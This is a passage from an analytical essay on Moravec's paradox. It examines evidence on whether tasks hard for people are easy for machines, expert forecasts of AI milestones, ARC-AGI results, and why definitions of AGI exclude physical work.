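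### Memorable cases

The forum post that traces the paradox to the availability heuristic makes a similar argument about memory. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Nobody is surprised that computers can add single digits and draw simple shapes, or that they struggle with geopolitical forecasting, so people tend to forget these cases and remember the program that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn. The post concludes that how hard a task is for people is mostly unrelated, rather than inversely related, to how hard it is for computers.

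This version fits the history of chess and mathematics better, because it doesn't assume that researchers ignored anything. The post's examples of tasks that are hard for both people and machines include protein folding and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have studied both extensively, but people rarely mention them when discussing the paradox.

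Examples also drop out over time. Narayanan observes that people used to cite computer vision in support of the paradox but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012. If people drop each example once machines can do the task well, the remaining examples will always fit the paradox.

However, neither argument shows that the true correlation is zero. The correlation across "all tasks" is undefined until somebody decides what counts as one task and how much weight each should have. Including a thousand sums that are easy for both people and machines, such as 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, would raise the correlation, while including a thousand household chores that robots can't do would lower it.

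### What the argument does not reach

The historical and computing claims still hold if the pattern comes from which tasks researchers study, because they concern particular skills rather than tasks in general. Moravec chose a striking contrast, and he could have chosen novel writing, which the computers of 1988 were also very bad at. But that failure doesn't contradict the historical claim, which covers only formal reasoning.

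The general rule is least reliable when people use it to forecast. Suppose someone wants to know whether machines will soon be able to do a new task that people find easy. The rule implies that they won't, but it is based on a sample that excluded tasks easy for both people and machines. To know whether the new task belongs in that sample, the forecaster would already have to know how hard it is for machines.

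### A test with a fixed list

Narayanan says nobody has tested the paradox empirically. A fair test would start with a list of tasks drawn up for another purpose. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is an obvious candidate, with about 19,000 task statements covering more than 900 occupations. One group would rate how hard each task is for people, without knowing how machines did. Another group would have machines attempt the tasks and grade the results. The list would have to include physical work, and the researchers would have to choose their measures and weights before seeing the results.

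No study seems to have done all of this, but a few have done parts of it. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three language models score the O*NET tasks on four factors that theory links to automation, including how much performance varies between people and how much data exists. Management, STEM and the sciences scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. Schaal built the index from Moravec's paradox and didn't measure whether a machine could do the tasks, so the ranking shows what the theory predicts for the whole economy but can't confirm it.

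*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did measure performance. It used up to two realistic written examples of each of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The models met this standard 60% of the time.

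The models did slightly worse on tasks that take people longer. The estimated success rate falls from 60% to about 53% when a task is ten times as long. In roughly half of the 22 job families, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Under the general rule, models should succeed more often on tasks that people find harder, so these results are evidence against it for office-type work, although a long task isn't always a difficult one.

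However, Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, which matter most for the paradox. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. The models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, because they only had to do the written part of the job. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), 43.9% of 17,893 O*NET tasks scored zero because they failed a test of physical feasibility. Without knowing how hard those tasks are for people, nobody can say what a test of the full list would show.

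In Anthropic's (2026) data on what people ask its Claude models to do, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that needed a college education and 70% of those that needed less than high school, which again goes slightly against the general rule. But Claude judged both the schooling needed and its own success, and users picked the tasks. The same data show how much the users' choice of tasks can matter. On a fixed set of tasks from the research group METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about two hours. On tasks that users brought to the Claude website, it succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests the difference arises because users break long tasks into steps and choose tasks they expect to work.

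### Hard for people in what sense?

A task can be hard for people in several senses, and the general rule may be true for some and false for others. If difficulty is measured by the share of people who succeed, the usual examples fit the rule, because nearly every adult can find a cup on a cluttered table and very few can prove a new theorem. Measuring difficulty by how much effort people feel gives much the same result, because finding the cup takes no noticeable effort.

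Measuring how hard a task is for people by training time can reverse the pattern. A five-year-old has spent most of roughly 20,000 waking hours looking at things, moving about and handling objects. Many people learn to play decent chess in far less time. If those hours count as training, seeing and handling objects are among the hardest things people learn, and it is no surprise that machines found them hard too. A defender of the paradox could reply that much of early childhood is growth rather than practice, or that the fair measure is how much extra training an adult needs. An adult can learn to fold a shirt in minutes but needs years to learn medicine, which fits the paradox again.

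Difficulty for machines also needs a definition. *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* asks whether it means the computation a task requires or the human effort needed to build a system that can do it. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) had already proposed an experiment to measure difficulty consistently for people and AI, because the usual methods gave conflicting estimates.

Several studies have since compared people and AI models on narrower sets of problems. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compares the share of students who got each question right with the models' results. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gives models six cognitive tasks designed for children. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who timed people on seven kinds of reasoning problem and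 counted the tokens that models produced before answering. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, used the same two measures on five kinds of puzzle, with 20 puzzles of each kind.

| Study | Difficulty for people | Relation to difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| German medical exams | Share of students who succeed | Correlation of 0.32 to 0.33 |
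| *LEVANTE-bench* | Share of correct answers | Positive between tasks, weakly positive within them |
| MIT | Time to answer | Positive between and within kinds of problem |
| Wang and colleagues, within one kind of puzzle | Time to answer | Average correlation of 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues, all puzzles together | Time to answer | Correlation of −0.51 to −0.32 |

Most of these results contradict the general rule. So does Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which found that questions people find easy are also easier for language models. The match was far from perfect, since models made errors on even the easiest questions. Perception tasks can also be easy for people but hard for models. On some perception tasks in *CogToM* (2026), a test of whether models understand what other people think and perceive, the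 human experts agreed on every answer, while the models averaged below 30%.

Wang and colleagues found that, within a single kind of puzzle, the examples that were harder for people were mostly harder for models too. But the arithmetic puzzles, which ask for a way to make 24 from four numbers, were on average the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. These differences between kinds of puzzle were large enough to make the overall correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models negative.

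A reader of the forum post had suggested something like this. On this view, recognizing objects and manipulating symbols each have their own scale of difficulty. The order of difficulty within each scale might be almost the same for people and machines, but people could be far ahead of machines on one scale and far behind on the other. The general rule would then fail when comparing two chess problems but could still hold when comparing chess with seeing.

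The puzzle experiment is too small to establish that, because its negative correlation depends on differences between only five kinds of puzzle. In the MIT experiment, arithmetic was the least demanding kind of problem for both people and models. Making 24 from four numbers requires searching for the right combination, while ordinary arithmetic only requires calculation. Replacing the 24 puzzle with ordinary arithmetic might change the sign of the correlation.

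## Which milestones came to count as hard

The founders of AI ranked chess and mathematical proofs near the top of human achievement. Moravec reversed this ranking in his 1998 essay on computer hardware, which describes a "landscape of human competence" where higher ground represents activities people are better at. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Everyone can do the activities on the peaks, but those lower down take great effort, and only a few people work on each.

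Moravec compared advancing computers to water slowly flooding this landscape. The water began to cover the lowlands in about 1950, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. He pictured the water as level because he thought that computers, as universal machines, have the same potential at every task. People are strong at whatever has long mattered for survival and weak at most other things, which is why the land is uneven.

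The landscape implies that machines should overtake people first at arithmetic, then at chess and proofs, and only later at moving around, handling things and dealing with people. Some of this came true. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2026 robots still struggle with ordinary kitchen tasks.

The landscape was a worse guide to progress in language. Moravec did not mark language on it, but conversation is a large part of social interaction, so it belongs somewhere near a peak. Chatbots could converse fluently by 2023, about three years before AI systems began settling famous open problems in mathematics. So the water reached part of a peak while some of the foothills were still dry. Moravec could reply that social interaction also includes reading a face or comforting a friend in person, and that typed conversation is only the lower slope. That seems fair, but the landscape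 has little predictive value if people redraw it after each surprise.

Research mathematics is a bigger problem for the landscape. Height stands for human competence, and people are much worse at finding new theorems than at proving easy ones, so research mathematics should lie below elementary logic and machines should have mastered it first. Instead, Hao Wang's program quickly proved the Logic Theorist's test theorems in the early years of AI, while machines took until 2026 to do research mathematics on a large scale, apart from rare successes such as EQP's proof in 1996. The landscape gets the order backwards within a single skill. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment by Wang, Insulla and Montanari, the harder examples of one kind of puzzle were mostly harder for models too. At best, the landscape predicts the order in which machines master whole kinds of skill.

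### What AI researchers expected

If AI researchers had adopted Moravec's ranking, they should have expected machines to do mathematics long before folding laundry. Three surveys of researchers' forecasts can be used to check this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. Each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 people. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and added seven tasks.

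The table shows the year by which respondents gave each milestone an even chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. A dash means the task was not yet in the survey. For several tasks, the 2023 report gives only the fact that the date fell within ten years.

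| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | Yes, by 2026 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Mostly, in 2026 |
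| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | – | – | 2050 | Yes, in 2026, but perhaps not unaided |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | By 2033 | In effect, in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | No clear demonstration |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 | No clear demonstration |
| Install the wiring in a new house | – | – | 2040 | No sign of it |

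Some of these verdicts are debatable. Alexander counts the history essay as a success for 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a post written that February, counts it as a failure. A history teacher had given ChatGPT's essay on the whaling industry a 5 out of 9. The post's author later thought GPT-4 would pass.

The Putnam verdict rests on the inference that systems that settle open research problems can presumably handle a student contest whose problems have known solutions. The full wording of the theorem milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, but OpenAI's hundreds of results in October 2026 were on existing open problems. The famous-problem milestone requires a solution without further human input, but Levent Alpöge worked with Claude models on the Riemann hypothesis, so a strict judge might want to see exactly what Alpöge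 contributed.

Nobody seems to have held the 5 km race, but Honor's robot ran a half marathon in about 50 minutes. Its average of 11 minutes 51 seconds per 5 km was almost a minute faster than the men's 5 km road world record.

Laundry might already be feasible in the survey's sense, even without a public demonstration. In April 2026 Generalist announced that its new model had reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). A laboratory with such a model could perhaps match a store employee within a year if it tried. But success at folding stiff boxes doesn't guarantee success at folding soft clothes.

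Small differences between the columns mean little, because Alexander uses the median of individual answers, while the other two columns come from curves that pool everyone's answers. This difference in method probably explains why the date for publishable theorems seems to move from 2037 to 2045. When Grace and colleagues compared 2022 and 2023 using the same method for both, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys had moved one year earlier on average. Among people who gave years rather than probabilities, the date for publishable theorems hardly changed.

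### Had the experts absorbed the paradox?

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach the laundry milestone in under six years and the Lego milestone in a little over eight, but the Putnam mathematics competition in 34 and publishable theorems in 43. This ranking is close to that of AI's founders and nearly the reverse of Moravec's. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, the 17 people who answered about laundry gave a median 80% chance that AI would reach that milestone within ten years.

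Researchers surveyed in 2023 had much the same view. Six tasks had forecast dates more than ten years away, and five of them were research: two in mathematics, two in machine learning, and one that involved working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The sixth, wiring a house, was the only physical task. Grace and colleagues also asked people to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts, with no manual trade in the top five.

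The 2016 group had some excuses. Neural networks had recently become good at recognizing photographs, so it was reasonable to think that robots would soon benefit. The respondents were also specialists in machine learning, and roboticists might have been more cautious in their forecasts about laundry. The only evidence on this is indirect. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median roboticist expected machines to match people in general by 2065, compared with 2061 for other AI experts. The difference is small, and Walsh did not ask about any particular physical task.

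Alexander suggests that few of the experts had a worked-out model of progress, so they may have picked a number of years that sounded right for the kind of task: about three for easy-sounding tasks, five to ten for medium ones, and about fifty for hard ones. If so, the dates should move later whenever somebody repeats the survey, and between 2016 and 2022 the typical date did move three years later. In the published version of the 2023 study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks compared with the 2016 results had moved later.

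This would explain the low ranking of laundry, because tasks that sound easy are usually easy for people. The video game Angry Birds is another example. Experts in both 2016 and 2022 expected it to be among the first milestones reached, but machines had still not beaten the best players when Alexander wrote.

The experts also underestimated progress in reasoning. The 2016 forecast for publishable theorems was about 33 years too late. The 2023 group still expected publishable theorems to take 22 years and a famous open problem to take 27, but both took about three. According to AI Impacts, the same group expected machines to write a bestselling novel by about 2030, long before they could do serious mathematics.

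Progress in language also surprised the experts. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The experts also predicted that it would take until 2027 for AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, a level that a program called Pluribus had reached in 2019.

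However, the experts were also too pessimistic about running, a physical task, so their errors were not simply pessimism about minds and optimism about bodies. The tasks on which they were clearly too optimistic involve hands. This fits the data explanation, since practice in simulation works much better for running than for handling cloth.

The early forecasts had some value. Alexander counted in 2023 that the 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six others too late. The scoring post gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. When the post's author shuffled the experts' dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts had some idea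 of which tasks would come first. The author also noticed that text and coding were already running ahead of expectations, while games and robotics were behind.

The 2022 group was worse at predicting the order in which machines would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order and the actual one. But by early 2023 only a few of their milestones had been settled, and their predictions for the most distant ones, such as research mathematics, could not yet be checked.

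### Puzzles that people find easy

Forecasters kept ranking mathematics as harder than laundry, but some test designers took the opposite lesson from the paradox and looked for tasks that are simple for people. The best known result is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The organizers intend every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly contest.

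By May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could solve 53% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that o3 solved only 3% of those in the second version, and treats any score below 5% as little more than noise.

"Easy for humans" has a slightly unusual meaning here. Chollet and colleagues removed puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. In tests with more than 400 people, panels solved every remaining puzzle, but the average person solved only 60%, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes. So the human score of 100% belongs to a group and not to a typical person. To see how much this rule lets through, suppose that only one person in five can solve a certain puzzle and that ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is:

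1 − 0.8¹⁰ − (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) ≈ 0.62

The puzzle would probably stay in the test even though most people can't do it.

Results on these tests are also not evidence for the general rule, because the designers look for puzzles that fit it. Narayanan's complaint about the paradox is that people selected examples this way without noticing. ARC-AGI's designers do it openly and with good reason, since a test that models already pass would not reveal what they lack.

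The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive environments similar to video games. A player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what the goal is, and then reach that goal. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

Those two results measure slightly different things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases its score on how many actions a player takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. Each level is worth between 0% and 115%, and the total is the average over all environments, capped at 100%. A model that finishes a level after many unnecessary actions gets very little credit. So a score under 1% shows that models were extremely inefficient, but not that they finished fewer than 1% of levels.

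Eight months later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%. It also scored 95.8% on the second version of the benchmark, where o3 had scored 3% a year and a half earlier.

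Of the two scores, 70.3% is the fairer comparison with someone playing the games for the first time, because people who take the test get no special arrangements. But the model was the same in both runs, so some of the missing 30 points must come from how the standard setup connects it to the test, rather than from an inability to work out the games.

On either score, a task that was easy for people did not necessarily stay hard for models. The tests identified tasks that the models of a particular year did badly, which gave developers a clear target. A defender of these tests could answer that their designers have three times found puzzles that people can do and the best models can't. If they can do it again with the models of 2027, people probably still have some advantage in learning unfamiliar things. The advantage is disappearing if designers need much longer to find such puzzles, or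 have to make them so intricate that most people fail too.

Folding laundry has been easy for people and hard for machines for much longer than any ARC puzzle, probably because machines can practise the puzzles more easily. An ARC environment runs on a computer, which can produce many similar games and score every attempt. A robot learning to fold shirts has neither advantage. How easy people find a task is therefore a weaker guide to how long it will stay hard for machines than whether a machine can easily attempt it a million times.

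### A model car and the date of general AI

A physical task can also change a forecast about AI in general. One of the most popular questions on the forecasting site Metaculus is when somebody will announce the first general AI system. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to show that it is a machine and can send text, images and audio. By Alexander's account, it must also answer questions in any field as an expert would, do well in programming interviews and put together a Lego set. The actual wording of the last condition requires a robot to assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from instructions.

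Because the system has to meet every condition, the overall date can't be earlier than the date for the slowest one. For any year t:

P(all conditions met by t) ≤ P(robot condition met by t)

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will meet all the other conditions by 2027, but sees only a 50% chance that the robot condition will be met by 2032. The forecaster's median date for general AI is then 2032, and further progress in mathematics, programming or conversation would not make it earlier.

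The robot condition could well be the slowest to be met. A detailed kit can have hundreds of parts. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing 200 steps in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. But a company could let its robot practise on one particular kit, which would be much easier than assembling whatever Lego set it was given.

The forecasts have moved in a way that fits this. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gives a median date of April 2030. By March 2026, forecasters had moved it almost two and a half years later, to September 2032, while models were improving quickly at mathematics and programming.

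The robot may not be the only reason, because the Turing test is also demanding and the group of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,800. Metaculus has an easier question about general AI that involves no robot. It requires a system that can pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test. But comparing the dates for the two questions would not isolate the effect of the robot, since the harder question also has tougher intellectual conditions. Forecasters would have to date the harder question with only the model car removed. Until they do, the 2032 date may reflect when they expect capable robot hands rather than when they expect AI to match people at intellectual work.

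## Why definitions of AGI leave out physical work

Most recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no physical requirement like the one in the Metaculus definition, which is to assemble a model car. They cover only cognitive work, meaning work that can be done entirely through a computer. Physical automation, meaning machines doing work that requires moving or handling things, is therefore a separate question.

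The term "AGI" did not at first clearly exclude physical work. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology to describe systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This could mean doing the physical work in a factory or only planning it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

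### The wording of the definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The definition doesn't mention bodies, sight or hearing. Plumbing and farming are economically valuable, so the natural reading includes them, but a system could fail at a great deal of work and still outperform humans at "most" of it. OpenAI has not clarified this, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, uses a similar work-based definition and notes that other framings lead to different forecasts.

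In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) give six principles for a good definition, including "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks". Metacognitive abilities include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. A system reaches the level they call Competent AGI if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, and they kept this principle in a September 2025 revision. In a footnote, they suggest that OpenAI's charter might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI intended this, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is fairly weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robots for now and still consider physical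 work part of AGI.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), takes slightly more account of the body. It divides human cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with a sample of adults on each. The perception faculty covers sight, hearing and text. The detailed list leaves out touch and smell for now because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. The generation faculty includes controlling "a body or robotic actuators" as well as writing, speaking and using a computer.

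Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores within a faculty, so it is unclear whether a system with no motor control could do well on generation. If the four abilities counted equally, a system with perfect scores for writing, speaking and computer use and zero for motor control would average 75%, which might still be higher than most people's average.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper tests ten kinds of ability, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Sight and hearing are two of the ten. A third, speed, includes reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including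 physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, repeats word for word a 2024 definition of "powerful AI", the term he uses instead of AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself for weeks. It would have "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including video, audio, a mouse and a keyboard. It would have no body, but it could control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

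Surveys of experts have usually used broader definitions. Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they call high-level machine intelligence. They asked another group when machines could do the same for every occupation, which they call full automation of labour. Both questions exclude cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, but neither excludes physical work. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and took its list of tasks from O*NET, which includes manual jobs.

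A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), excludes physical tasks. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Grace and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different term, which covers all tasks, including physical ones.

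| Definition | Perception | Body |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues | Unclear | Not required |
| Burnell and colleagues | Sight and hearing | Motor control listed, but perhaps not essential |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sight and hearing, but not touch | Excluded |
| Amodei | Video and audio | None, but can control robots |
| Grace and colleagues, both questions | Implied | Implied |
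| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 survey | Implied | Implied |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Unclear | Excluded |
| AI Futures Project | Unclear | Apparently excluded |

A few tests do require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. One of Gary Marcus's tasks for AGI is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do, also includes physical work.

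### Reasons for the separation

Morris and colleagues note that physical abilities seem to lag behind non-physical ones. That alone is a poor reason to leave physical abilities out of a definition of AGI. Machines lagged at research mathematics for decades, and that was no reason to stop counting mathematics as intelligence.

The lag is a better reason for having two dates instead of one. A single date for both cognitive and physical ability shows when the slower one will arrive and hides progress in the faster one. Morris and colleagues don't make this argument, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close. It points out that AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI. It proposes focusing less on AGI and more on specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert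 virology and autonomous AI research. Another option is to keep the term AGI but exclude physical tasks from its definition.

Cognitive systems could also transform research before robots are common. Amodei's definition is meant to identify the level of AI that raises concerns for civilization, and a system doesn't need a body to write the code for its successor. In January, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. If the definition also required physical work, AI might not meet it until most of the change had happened. That would explain why the definition leaves physical work out, although this is an inference.

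Cognitive tasks are also cheaper to test, although neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues give this as their reason. A model can be asked a thousand questions overnight, while a thousand attempts at cooking require robots, kitchens and cleaning staff. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI definitions, argues that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into measurable tests. This is right, since it is easier to agree on whether a shirt is folded than on whether a history essay is insightful. Cost is a good reason to test physical skills later or less often, but not to leave them out of a definition.

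Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason. They want to measure "the capabilities of the mind" and not the quality of its sensors and actuators, the motors and other parts that move a robot. It seems wrong to call a machine less intelligent because it has a weak motor, but this reason supports a narrower exclusion than the one they make. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats controlling sensors and actuators as a matter for AI, but not their strength or energy use. On that view, a robot that fumbles a cup despite having a good hand has a problem with its mind. Moravec's comparison was also mainly about control, since a one-year-old has weak arms but still handles objects well.

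Hendrycks and colleagues based their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to which test results tend to go together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version has 16 broad cognitive abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and psychomotor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. McGrew is one of their co-authors, so they presumably knew what they were omitting. The theory does not settle whether physical skills should be left out, because psychologists have counted some of them as abilities of the mind.

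None of these passages cites Moravec's paradox as a reason for leaving out physical work. Morris and colleagues come closest by mentioning the lag in physical abilities, but they present it as an observation about current technology and make no claim about computation or evolution. Burnell and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the same pattern, arguing that tests should include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Erdil uses the paradox to forecast which jobs AI will automate first, not to define AGI.

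### How much work needs a body

An obvious objection to leaving out physical work is that much human work is physical. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) provide probably the best recent figures in *The Delegation Divide*. They had two language models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks by how much an AI agent with no body could do, and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. By this measure, agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time worldwide, but all of the work in tasks that make up only 2.5%.

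The share that agents could at least partly take over is 48.7% in high-income countries, 31.0% in middle-income countries and 22.5% in low-income countries, where more people work in farming, crafts and manual labour. The statistical relationship with income has a slope of 7.23 percentage points per log point, so doubling a country's income per person goes with an increase of about:

7.23 × ln 2 ≈ 5 percentage points

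These figures may overstate or understate the share of work that is cognitive, and they don't estimate how many jobs people can do remotely. Some tasks need no body but have other barriers. The law may require a person to sign, the work may depend on personal trust, or an agent may lack access to the necessary systems. Other tasks count as partly delegable even though somebody has to do an essential physical step. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* separately rated O*NET tasks and found that 43.9% failed a test of physical feasibility, without weighting them by the number of workers. So perhaps half of the work in rich countries needs a body, and considerably more in poor ones.

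That makes OpenAI's wording hard to apply, because "most" work could mean most hours or most value. Suppose that 40% of working hours go to cognitive work and that it pays twice as much per hour as physical work. Its share of total pay is then:

(0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 57%

A machine that beat people at all of this work but could do nothing else would meet the charter's condition if work is measured by its value, but not if it is measured by hours.

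Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their definition concerns human-level intelligence, not the economy, which is why they define Replacement AI separately. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper behind the test on freelance projects, also argues that an AI that automated all current remote work, without merely fitting itself to those particular jobs, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills and so could take on new jobs as they appeared. This is a good argument that remote work is a demanding test of intelligence, but it doesn't make the other half of the work less important. People who announce AGI under such a definition should expect listeners to assume that it can do a builder's job.

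### Whether intelligence depends on a body

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate intelligence from the body. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews findings in neuroscience, concludes that people need a body to develop advanced cognition, including language, and infers that AGI will need one too. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A call for embodied AI*, call for agents that perceive, act, remember and learn. They present this as the next fundamental step towards AGI and contrast it with the static learning of language models. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) describes embodiment as either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition, and proposes five levels of embodied AGI, starting with help on a few elementary tasks.

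If a machine can become intelligent only by living in a body, a purely cognitive definition of AGI still works, because any machine that passes the cognitive tests will have had a body. Morris and colleagues accept that embodiment may turn out to be critical on some paths to AGI, but they don't want the definition to depend on that unsettled question. That seems sensible, and it fully answers the claim that a machine needs a body to become intelligent.

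The evidence that intelligence can develop only through a body has also become weaker. Kremelberg's evidence is about how people develop, but machines have since learned to converse and prove difficult theorems from text and computer-checked practice. They may still have gained something from the bodily experience of the people who wrote the text, or their weaknesses at spatial tasks may come from never having moved around. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes a middle position.

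The claim that intelligence by definition includes having a body is harder to refute, because it is partly a choice of words. One can reasonably say that an adult who understands kitchens knows how to cook in one, and that a written description of cooking shows only part of that knowledge. But people who lose the use of their hands don't become less intelligent in the ordinary sense, and they can often tell a helper exactly what to do. This suggests that a definition should at least distinguish knowing what to do from being able to do it, though a robot that has a good hand but controls it badly falls somewhere between the two.

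### The founders' bias again

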